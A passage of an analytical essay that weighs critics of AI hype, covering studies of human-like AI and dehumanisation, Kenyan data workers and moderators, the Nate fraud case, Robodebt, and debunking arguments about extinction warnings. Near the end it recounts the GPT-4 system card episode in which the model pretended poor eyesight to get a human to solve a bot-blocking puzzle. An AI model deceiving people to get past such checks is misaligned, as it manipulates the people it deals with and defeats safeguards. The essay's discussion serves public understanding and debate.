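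On either reading, Altman puts himself on the same level as everyone else. The tweet doesn't rank people by their resemblance to machines, so the argument from ranking can't explain what is wrong with it.

Bender could answer that Altman can call himself a parrot without risking his job, while a translator may lose hers if her employer takes the idea seriously. This is a good reason to be suspicious when someone who sells language models says that people are no different. But the harm then depends on what the employer believes and does, and an employer who thinks the translator is a unique human being could just as easily dismiss her because she is too expensive.

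### Mechanism, intention and a crowded word

Some philosophers and scientists take the computational metaphor literally, and *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) defends that position. Accepting it needn't reduce anyone's rights. A surgeon who regards the heart as a pump doesn't care less about the patient. If rights rest on something like the capacity to suffer, explaining how the brain produces suffering doesn't change them.

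Seeing humans as mechanisms can even widen moral concern. Agüera y Arcas points out that Descartes called animals "mere machines" and dismissed their pain as a mechanical response. Anyone who thinks human pain is mechanical too can't dismiss an animal's pain for that reason. In the blog post, he places the question of who counts as a person in a history that includes the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage.

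Baria and Cross concede more to this objection than Bender's summary of them suggests. They allow that brains, laptops and phones may all literally be computers under an abstract mathematical definition, but reply that a true statement can still mislead. Their example is that a gun is literally a hole-puncher, but it would be unwise to run a publicity campaign saying so if people then started perforating their documents with rifles. Bender can likewise accept whatever neuroscience concludes about the brain and object only to how companies and executives use the idea that it is a computer. Her claim then becomes a prediction about how listeners will respond, and it needs to be tested.

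Another problem is that the word "dehumanisation" covers so much. Giving a robot a white casing, if it is wrong at all, is a very different wrong from patrolling according to skewed arrest records. Using the same word for both makes the robot sound worse than it is or the policing sound milder. The various forms also need different remedies. Better records might improve the patrols, but no amount of better data will make it possible to tell from a face whether someone is a criminal.

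Bender could reply that most of the six forms replace a person's own point of view with something easier for others to process, such as a category, an arrest count or an ID number. This fits digital physiognomy, ground lies, irrelationality and ghost work well, but not the white robot, which replaces nobody's point of view. To include the white robot, she needs Weheliye's idea of a society that sorts people into more and less human. So she can defend the list only by using two different ideas of dehumanisation.

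Bender's definition also groups together a state of mind, an act and an experience, though any of them can occur without the others. Someone may demean people without contempt, and people may feel demeaned by something harmless or fail to notice an insult. Agüera y Arcas, for example, is an unlikely person to accuse of failing to see others as human. In 2017 he wrote an essay against digital physiognomy with Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell, who later co-wrote the parrots paper. Bender cites the essay in the same slides in which she criticizes him.

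Bender says only that he "ends up" dehumanising people, which describes a result rather than a motive. She can fairly add that the result is what matters to the person affected. If a face-reading program rejects a job applicant, its designers' good intentions don't help the applicant. Still, most people hear "dehumanising" as an accusation of contempt, so a critic who means only the effect would do well to say so.

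### What human-like machines do to our view of people

Some studies have directly tested the prediction that human-like machines lower people's regard for one another. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) ran five preregistered online experiments. They expected people to put a machine that seems to have feelings in roughly the same category as human beings. Because people would still see the machine as less human than a person, their idea of a person would shift down towards it.

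In the table, the group that saw the more human-like machine comes first. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Participants | What the groups saw | Result | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers: 3.04 against 2.64 out of 7 | 0.38 |
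| 451 | The same videos, with a description of moderate abilities | Dehumanisation of people in general: 3.32 against 2.99 out of 7 | 0.32 |
| | The same videos, with a description of extreme abilities | Dehumanisation of people in general: 2.83 against 3.16 out of 7 | −0.37 |
| 651 | An AI therapist, or a program that summarises surveys | Dehumanisation of people in general: 3.12 against 2.86 out of 7 | 0.21 |
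| 280 | An article saying that AI can respond to emotions with empathy, or that it can't really feel them | Humanness of an average person: 77.8 against 83.4 out of 100 | 0.27 |
| 331 | A virtual assistant that adapts to customers' emotions, or one that summarises their details | Humanness of a human operator: 83.7 against 88.3 out of 100 | 0.23 |

The harsh treatment in the robot experiment included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Two of the other experiments involved real money. In one, participants read about working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose which shop's $25 gift card they wanted if they won a draw. Of those who had read about empathetic AI, 65 per cent chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52 per cent of the others. In the other experiment, on virtual assistants, 37 per cent of the group with the emotionally skilled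 assistant gave a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff, compared with 50 per cent of the other group.

The effects are small but mostly in the direction Kim and McGill predicted. Several only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a replication by another team would be reassuring. The drop in regard is also modest in absolute terms. Even readers of the article about empathetic AI rated an average person at 78 and AI at 41.

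It is less clear that the change in regard caused the change in behaviour. An article full of praise for AI might make people like a technology company more, and people who read that software handles customers' emotions might think the staff need less support. Kim and McGill's statistical models are consistent with such explanations. The path from seeing a machine as more human-like, to seeing people as less so, to the gift card has a value of 0.04, while the total effect is 0.51. For donations, the figures are 0.03 and 0.54. Dividing these figures doesn't give an exact share of the effect, but most of the difference in behaviour seems to have arisen in some other way.

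The results support Bender in one respect, because they show that presenting AI as human-like can lower people's regard for other people. In the gift card experiment, a few paragraphs of text were enough to do this. The earlier experiments on wording found little effect, but they measured trust and blame rather than regard for human beings. They aren't fully comparable with the gift card experiment, because Kim and McGill changed what the article claimed about AI as well as how it was worded.

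The details fit her argument less well. Baria and Cross blame the prestige of unemotional reasoning, so a brilliant machine without feelings should do the most harm. Kim and McGill tested such a machine, a program that made intricate medical diagnoses. Participants who read about it did not dehumanise people significantly more than those who read about the survey program (2.92 against 2.86, *p* = 0.52). Dehumanisation rose among those who read about the therapist, the machine with apparent feelings. The result is better evidence against companies that sell artificial friends than against neuroscientists who call the brain a computer.

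Extreme abilities reversed the effect. Among people told that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, those who watched it dance thought more highly of human beings than those who watched it do parkour. Kim and McGill argue that people contrast themselves with such a robot because it is obviously a different kind of thing. If that also holds for intelligence, advertisements for superhuman machines may do less damage to our view of one another than advertisements for caring ones. The experiment varied only the robot's senses, so we don't yet know whether it does.

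In LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, Kim says that people "may start treating real humans more like machines". The "may" is appropriate, and the headline should have been similarly qualified, because the experiments measured attitudes within minutes of a single video or text.

The experiments also measured attitudes to people in general, to workers and to customer service staff. No participant was asked to rate a Deafblind person, or to compare people who are good at mathematics with people who aren't, so the experiments can't show whether the computational metaphor makes anyone rank people. A further experiment could test this by having one group read that the brain is a computer, then asking everyone to rate the humanness of people with and without various disabilities. If Bender is right, the gap between those ratings should be wider in the group that read the metaphor.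 If that group's ratings were lower by the same amount for everyone, the metaphor would be dehumanising people equally, as Altman's tweet does.

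## Data workers and the people AI systems are used on

Bender counts ghost work as a form of dehumanisation, but the people who do it complain mostly about pay, secrecy and trauma. Those problems are easier to document than dehumanisation, which is a state of mind. It is harder to tell whether exaggerated claims about AI cause the harm, or whether these workers would be just as badly off if AI were described accurately.

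"Marginalisation", the usual word for what happens to data workers and the people AI systems are used on, can mean at least three things. People are *unseen* when others rely on their work, or make decisions about them, without knowing they exist. They are *misdescribed* when a record or software falsely describes them as, for example, thieves or debtors. They are *unheard* when the people in charge know who they are and what they want, but can ignore them.

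People can be unseen, misdescribed or left without a say, and any of these can happen without the others. Robert Williams was misdescribed but not unseen when Detroit police arrested him on a false facial recognition match. Facebook's former moderators in Nairobi have been in the news for years but still have no judgment on their claims. Publicity can help people who are unseen, and better records can help people who are misdescribed, but neither gives them a say.

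### Data work through a system's life

Data work starts before there is a system to sell. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan who appears in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), has spent eight years labelling data, mainly for outsourcing firms, which do tasks like tagging photos and annotating video for companies such as Meta and Google. Michael Geoffrey Asia, another Kenyan, spent eight hours a day watching pornography and noting what happened in every frame, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

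Once a language model can produce text, workers compare its answers and mark the better ones. They also read and label examples of the kinds of text it should not produce. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that Kenyans who did this labeling for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, $12.50 an hour.

Moderators check what people post online. The same outsourcing firms often do both moderation and other data work for AI, and companies can use moderators' decisions to train automatic filters. Moderation is still less obviously AI work, since Facebook would need moderators even without chatbots.

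People also step in when software fails. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri give the example of a ride-hailing driver who has shaved off his beard. When the app asks him for a selfie and the software can't match it to the picture on file, a woman in India has to decide quickly whether the two photos show the same man. He loses work if she gets it wrong, and neither he nor his passenger knows she is involved.

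Gray and Suri explain how the technology hides her from the client. The client's programmer writes a line of code that sends out two photos and gets back a yes or no. The request goes through an *application programming interface*, or API, the same kind of connection a programmer would use to fetch a weather forecast, so her work looks to the client like the output of software. The client doesn't learn who did the task, how long she waited for it or whether she can live on the fee.

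Labelling platforms can easily drop workers. In March 2024, the platform Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries. Mophat Okinyi describes the shutdown in a report for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a collection of reports, comics and films by data workers.

The Weizenbaum Institute, the Technical University of Berlin and DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, launched the Data Workers' Inquiry in 2024, as Dachwitz reported in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*. According to DAIR's *Data Workers' Inquiry*, the project adapts Karl Marx's 1880 questionnaire for workers, and 16 data workers on four continents contributed. The workers help decide what to investigate, instead of answering someone else's questions.

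Sixteen people can't show how common their experiences are, especially when some of them are labour organisers and a prominent critic's institute helps run the project. But they can report things an outsider might never think to ask about. After his shift annotating pornography, Asia worked a second job as the person behind AI sex chatbots. He exchanged messages with lonely people he suspected were in the United States, using whichever persona an algorithm assigned him.

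Employers also use software to supervise moderators. One testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes financial penalties for workers who missed their targets, even when the material was complex and unclear. A moderator who takes time to work out whether a post in a local dialect is a threat or a joke may therefore earn less than one who guesses.

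### The moderators in Nairobi

Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, once did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). Within a few weeks of starting, one of its moderators, a former university science teacher whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, saw his friends' faces. Other moderators described spending hours on end watching videos of people molesting children and killing women, without enough access to counsellors, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

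Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. He said Sama paid its staff irregularly and sacked him for trying to form a union. About 185 other moderators filed a second case in March 2023, after Sama dismissed them. They say Majorel, the firm that took over the work, then refused to consider them for jobs. They are seeking $1.6 billion.

The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in more than 140 of the former moderators. He made the diagnoses for the lawsuit, and people who join a lawsuit over their health are more likely to be ill than those who don't, so the figure doesn't show how common PTSD is among all moderators. But even if everyone outside the lawsuit was well, more than 140 people with PTSD would be a terrible toll for one office.

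Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the local industry standard and to provide trained practitioners on site. The claim about pay may well be true, but according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*, moderators in Africa earn much less than those in Europe and the United States who apply the same rules to the same kind of material. The claim about support conflicts more directly with what the moderators say, and a court could settle it by checking how many counsellors Sama employed and when staff could see them.

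So far the courts have mostly decided who can be sued. In June 2023 a labour court judge called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", which the campaign group Foxglove thought was a world first (*Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation*). TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Meta could face trial in Kenya, but also threw out an order that had suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on pay. Losing that income made it harder for them to wait while the case continued.

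The moderators expected rulings on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them. Naftali Wambalo, one of the claimants, told allAfrica (2026), in *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*, that the delay added to the harm. A later allAfrica article, *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*, describes an order requiring a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The order is useful to the moderators, but it is less of a victory than the headline suggests because it does not decide anything about how they were treated.

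According to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, the group case was back before the labour court on 19 October, and its claims were still unproven. The claims include human trafficking, modern slavery and union-busting. In April, Sama had announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta was ending another large contract. By then, Sama had given up moderation and was labelling AI data for Meta.

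### Nate's purchasing assistants

The American prosecution of Albert Saniger is the clearest case of an automation claim that allegedly hid human workers. Saniger founded Nate, which said its shopping app could complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. When a customer chose a pair of trainers, for example, and pressed "buy", AI would supposedly select the size and enter the address and card details.

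According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases automatically. Saniger allegedly used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, called "purchasing assistants", to enter the orders by hand. He had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked reliably.

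The civil complaint by the SEC (2025), the US financial regulator, gives more detail about the alleged deception. In February 2020 an investor asked how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, and over 99 per cent on the sites that mattered most. Five weeks later the investor put in $4 million. In June 2021, the month a second funding round closed, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

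Saniger also allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. He restricted employees' access to the automation figures, calling them a trade secret. Most of Nate's employees, like its customers, therefore did not see the contractors.

In October 2021 a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog of purchases, and Nate opened a second call centre in Romania. This suggests that people, rather than a neural network, were processing many of the purchases. That autumn the company began to automate some orders with simple bots of the kind Saniger had disparaged to investors.

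Saniger raised more than $40 million. After a news article cast doubt on the technology in June 2022, he failed to raise more, and Nate closed in January 2023. He has pleaded not guilty, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The First Real Test* (June 2026) that both the criminal and civil cases were at an early stage. All of the government's claims about Nate are still allegations.

Prosecutors name the investors as victims and say such frauds also divert money from honest start-ups. They mention the purchasing assistants only to show that the software didn't work. The case exposed these contractors' work, but neither the prosecutors nor the SEC say what the contractors earned, how they were treated or what happened to them when the company shut.

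### A false match and a false debt

Many of the present harms that Hanna and Bender list in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, such as wrongful arrests, involve AI systems misdescribing people. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna cites another example from Sasha Costanza-Chock's work: airport body scanners tend to flag trans people's bodies as anomalies.

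Williams's arrest is one of the best documented cases, and the state police claimed surprisingly little for the software. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2020 that their printout naming Williams carried a warning that the match was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or grounds for arrest. Detectives then showed his photo, among others, to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft. She picked him out, but because she knew the thief only from the footage, her choice added very little to the software's match.

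Police held Williams for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case, and he sued. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop its officers arresting people based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that merely follows from one. The line-up rule matters because police could otherwise have kept using witnesses to back up the software's matches.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, did far more damage with much simpler technology. Ministers promised that automated checks would recover well over a billion dollars in overpaid benefits. The system divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the income they had reported while claiming benefits.

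Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while unemployed. Robodebt would divide her A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights, treat the resulting A$1,000 as her income in each fortnight of unemployment, and demand money back. She would then have to prove that she didn't owe it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

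The government pursued more than 400,000 people in this way. A royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2023 it found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The government had already agreed to refund or cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more.

Division by 26 wouldn't ordinarily be called artificial intelligence, but Hanna told KQED that people now apply the label "AI" to automated decisions about social services. The people who received false debts had to dispute an official result whose basis they couldn't see, as they would have if a neural network had produced it.

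### If the marketing were accurate

If the charges are true, accurate marketing would have helped Nate's investors most, but it is much less clear that it would have helped the purchasing assistants. If the investors had known that people in the Philippines were typing in the orders, they might have kept their money, and without it the call centre jobs that the alleged lie concealed would not have existed.

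Telling the public that people moderate Facebook would have changed very little for the moderators. In 2023 Meta told the news agency AFP that its moderators worked at more than 20 sites and dealt with over two million posts a day. That information was public, and people still had to watch the videos.

Outsourcing explains more of data workers' situation, and honest advertising would not change it. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), a tribute to a moderator who had worked on TikTok in Kenya, describes how outsourcing firms must deliver a lot of work quickly or risk losing their contracts. The firms pass this pressure on to their staff. When the staff complain, the client can answer, as Meta did in court, that it didn't employ them.

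The supply chain for data work can also be hard to trace. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya new report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* describes research that followed data work from 39 African countries to subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and on to clients including Meta and OpenAI. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025), which several moderators co-wrote, links the shift of this work to Africa with precarious conditions.

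Secrecy contracts also harm data workers. Okinyi and Oyange (2026), who audited the conditions of moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, used European data protection law to obtain employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that the workers had never received. Workers who must keep secrets under an agreement they have never seen can hardly tell which complaints it forbids, so it is safest for them not to complain at all.

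The critics' argument about hype is most persuasive when it concerns secrecy. If a company exaggerates how automated its product is, the data workers are best placed to correct the claim, but a non-disclosure agreement may stop them. Banning such agreements might therefore reduce hype more than teaching the public how neural networks work.

Weak law is a plausible third cause, but the evidence is mixed. Jessica Pidoux has said that companies choose countries such as Kenya because the government is "a bit fragile". Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side in another case, over posts that allegedly led to a killing. Yet Kenya's courts have repeatedly refused to let Meta out of the moderators' lawsuits. The courts have so far been slow, though, and a moderator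 who can't afford treatment may not be able to wait for a ruling.

The detectives in Williams's case ignored an accurate warning. Exaggerated claims about facial recognition may have made them more willing to trust the match, but they needed a rule against relying on it, and Detroit adopted one only after he sued. Honesty would have helped more in the Robodebt case. If each letter had explained that the government had assumed equal earnings in every fortnight, many people would have spotted the mistake at once. But the central wrong was that the government demanded money without a legal basis, and a candid letter wouldn't have changed that.

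Bender could answer that hype keeps the public from thinking about data workers, so nobody presses for their protection. She told KQED that describing AI as if it acted by itself "shifts the people out of the frame". That may be true, but the moderators' case gives some reason to doubt that public attention would help, because years of publicity have brought them neither a verdict nor, according to one claimant, any mental health care.

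### What workers want

Many data workers want to keep the work. Gray and Suri studied such workers in India and the United States and found that many valued choosing their hours, for example so they could look after relatives. The Nairobi moderators challenged their dismissal and complained that another firm had shut them out of the same jobs, which suggests that escaping moderation was not their only wish. When Remotasks closed its accounts, Okinyi thought the loss of the work important enough for a separate report.

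This doesn't mean that they accept the conditions. People may need a wage badly enough to put up with almost anything, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* reports that some of the moderators were migrants who would have had to leave Kenya if they lost their jobs. But it does count against treating the disappearance of data work as a remedy. The 1,108 people whom Sama planned to lay off in April would escape its conditions but lose their wages.

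Two Kenyan organisations, the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union, ask for fair pay, transparent contracts and psychological support. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, which campaigns on technology companies' conduct in Africa, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The claimants in Nairobi also want their case to end.

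Some data workers also want recognition. "AI is African intelligence", the slogan in 404 Media's headline, is a claim about who deserves credit for the technology, and the workers and the critics of hype agree on this. Most of the workers' practical demands, such as contracts they can read, don't depend on how capable AI turns out to be.

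## Do ideology and commercial interest discredit warnings of catastrophe?

Data workers can describe their working day from experience, but nobody can check a prediction that AI will kill everyone that way. People who doubt this prediction therefore often look at who is making it. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres say that the people trying to build AGI, and many of those who fear it, belong to a group of movements with roots in eugenics. Bender and others say that the fear helps companies sell software. Critics use both claims as *debunking arguments*, which try to discredit a belief by explaining why people hold it.

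### What a debunking argument can show

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes anyone who swallows it believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you learn that someone slipped you the pill, you should stop trusting your belief, because you would hold it whoever had won. But you would be wrong to conclude that Napoleon won, since he did lose.

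A belief is suspect, then, if its holders would have it whether or not it were true. Probability theory makes this more exact. Call the danger *D* and somebody's warning about it *W*. The warning should change the odds that the danger is real as follows:

odds of *D* after the warning = odds of *D* before the warning × P(*W* | *D*) / P(*W* | not *D*)

The fraction is the chance that this person would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were imaginary.

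Suppose you think there is a 2 per cent chance that a danger is real, and then a company warns you about it. If the company was 90 per cent likely to warn you whether or not the danger was real, your estimate should stay at 2 per cent. Then a scientist with nothing to sell warns you too. If she was 60 per cent likely to do so given a real danger and 10 per cent likely otherwise, her warning was six times as likely if the danger is real, and your estimate should rise to about 11 per cent. Warnings from fifty more scientists who all got the idea from her would add very little.

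So even a completely successful debunking argument only removes a warning's value as evidence. It can't lower your estimate below the 2 per cent you started with. Richard Seymour went much further in September when he wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" (quoted in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips, 2026). His reason was that technology executives had been saying such things for over a decade as "a PR game". If he is right about the executives, that is a good reason to ignore them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

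A warning does not become worthless because it serves the person who gives it. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fires are still a real danger. The debunking argument depends on showing that people would have given the warning even if there were no danger, which is much harder than showing that they gain from it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The ideological version comes from a 2024 paper by Gebru and the former longtermist Torres. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines them roughly as follows. *Transhumanists* want to radically enhance human beings, for example by giving them indefinitely long lives. *Extropians* and *cosmists* want to settle space and create posthuman minds. *Singularitarians* expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. *Rationalists* belong to a community, founded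 by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better. *Effective altruists* try to do as much good as they can using reason and evidence, and *longtermists* hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres came to the subject with different interests. At an event held by the news site Truthdig, *Truthdig's What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had mainly wanted to write about "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". They used the acronym because several people in the paper, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had links to most of the seven movements, and listing the movements each time had become unmanageable.

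Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's argument, which has these main premises:

1. The seven movements descend from early eugenics by way of transhumanism, and many people belong to more than one of them.
2. They share a belief that advanced technology will lead to either paradise or doom.
3. The discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists persist among them, for instance in a preoccupation with IQ.
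4. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have spent tens of billions of dollars on them, and this has motivated much of the research on AGI.
5. The attempt to build AGI has produced systems without a defined purpose, which nobody can test properly and which harm marginalised groups.
6. Describing this work as "safety" helps companies evade responsibility for the harm.

Torres has added elsewhere that longtermists would regard the deaths of 8 billion people as a smaller tragedy than the loss of the trillions who might have lived after them. Torres argues that this reasoning could justify neglecting or even harming living people for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

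The history is the best-documented part. Torres describes in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* how Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took part in the Extropian movement and later founded the Singularity Summit with the investor Peter Thiel. The conference helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get early funding from Thiel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was an early effective altruist. This history helps explain why a few companies set out to build AGI rather than narrower products such as better translation software.

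Torres also claims that a complete explanation of the race for superintelligence has to mention all seven movements. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the movements are to blame for the race. A complete explanation would also have to mention the gamers whose purchases funded the development of graphics chips, and they are not to blame.

The point about testing doesn't depend on what the pioneers of AGI believed. A car maker can crash-test a car because everyone knows what a car is for, but a company that sells a system for every purpose can't list the situations in which the system has to work.

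These premises do not include the claim that warnings of extinction are false. Gebru and Torres mostly attack the project of building AGI, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, accuses the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability". To discredit the warnings, a critic must also claim that people give them because of the ideology and would do so regardless of the evidence.

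### Ancestry, membership and future people

Transhumanism has a connection with eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. But a bad origin doesn't make an idea false. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical measure of correlation, and nobody rejects a medical study for using it. New Lines Magazine applies the same principle to Yudkowsky. It describes his 122-chapter Harry Potter fan fiction and a panic among his followers about a vengeful future AI, then says it doesn't mean to dismiss him.

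Anyone can make this kind of argument, too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the views of Gebru, Torres and other critics of technology to older religious assumptions that they may not know they hold. A commenter objected that Gebru and Torres don't oppose progress and technology as a whole. The objection rightly addresses what they believe rather than where they might have got their beliefs.

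Gebru has sometimes assigned people to the group on thin evidence. In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. According to People of Color in Tech (2023), Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". But people cite Bostrom because he wrote one of the best-known books about the danger. If citing him makes someone a member, almost any scholar who takes the danger seriously will count as one, so we should expect everyone who warns of extinction to be a member.

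Torres now uses a stricter test, while noting that Gebru may not share it. A TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create a new posthuman species, either by transforming ourselves or by building machines to succeed us. This makes the label much more informative, but it also excludes many of the people warning of catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, announced plans in September for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, a ban that someone who longed for a universe full of digital minds would be unlikely to want.

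The members also disagree about how dangerous AI is. As Brennan points out, Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone and wants to stop the research. The investor Marc Andreessen, also on Gebru and Torres's list, thinks AI may be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cost lives. If the same ideology can produce either view, it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky is frightened.

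Torres answers this in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* by imagining a party in Silicon Valley where the guests quarrel over whether people should merge with machines, live on as software or make way for something better, but all expect superintelligence soon. Brennan accepts that such shared assumptions exist and compares them to the belief in elections, which Republicans and Democrats share but a medieval peasant would find remarkable.

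The debunking argument therefore works better against the belief that superintelligence is coming than against the belief that it will be hostile. People who have spent twenty years at parties like this one may well expect superintelligence sooner than the evidence warrants. But Hinton and many others who expect it came to their view through research on AI, so the parties can't fully explain the belief.

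The charge about future people is the easiest to check, because it takes only arithmetic. About 8 billion people are alive. If Hubinger is right that there is more than a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, the expected number of deaths is more than 800 million, without counting anyone unborn. If his figure is a hundred times too high, the expected number is still about 8 million. The case for prioritising extinction depends on future people only when the probability is tiny. At one chance in a billion, the expected number of deaths among the living is eight, so someone who still made preventing extinction their first priority would have to be counting the trillions of people who might live in the future.

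Brennan says hardly anyone who works on AI risk reasons from such tiny chances. Most expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial. In Brennan's view, the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about the facts. Longtermists might even care more than other people about climate change, because it will mostly affect people not yet born.

Torres, for example, fears extinction but is not a longtermist. In passages Brennan quotes, they write that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

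Some longtermists have written things that alarm people. In his doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because of the wider effects. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* calls Torres's use of three sentences from the thesis "particularly egregious" selective quotation. Many readers will dislike Beckstead's suggestion even in context. It is a reason to distrust his advice on foreign aid, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

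Torres makes a small debunking argument in the same exchange, noting in *A Harmful Idea* that the critic Avital Balwit worked at an institute run by Bostrom and was therefore defending her boss's views. But Torres also reproduced Balwit's entire essay and answered it point by point. Those answers are more useful than her employment record for judging whether she was right.

### Fear as a sales method

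The commercial version of the argument is simpler and has convinced more people. It partly goes back to Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, who coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Critics can do this without bad motives. A professor with no shares in any AI company engages in criti-hype if she believes a start-up's brochure but predicts harm where it promises benefits. She can correct the mistake by checking whether the product does what the brochure claims.

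Bender argued in a 2023 Mastodon thread, quoted in The Nation, that warnings of doom suggest the software is powerful, "even magically so", because anything that could take over the world must be amazing. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", or frightening people to convince investors that their models are powerful. The BBC took up the argument in a 2026 article, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". According to Tech Policy Lab, Bender and other critics told the BBC that the warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

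Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the most concrete example. The historian Yuval Noah Harari likes to tell a story in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. His version closely follows OpenAI's *system card*, a document in which a company describes a model's training, failures and risks. But the system card leaves out the testers' prompts and interventions. The article suggests that OpenAI may have made its product sound scarier than it was because such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy".

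The story's omission of the human help GPT-4 received matters more than the possible motive for it. Leaving out that help gave a false impression of what GPT-4 did by itself, even if OpenAI's staff left it out through carelessness. The suggestion about advertising only offers a possible reason for the omission.

On Duran's podcast in November, Gebru said she takes the hidden message of the warnings to be that the machine god will bring utopia if "the vanguards of humanity" control it, and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She also pointed out that the billionaires who talk about the danger have been funding the field for years. Her account explains the odd fact that people who say a technology may kill everyone are hurrying to build it. But they may instead be hurrying because they think somebody will build it anyway and prefer to get there first, in which case they could be sincere about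 the danger and still be badly wrong about what to do.

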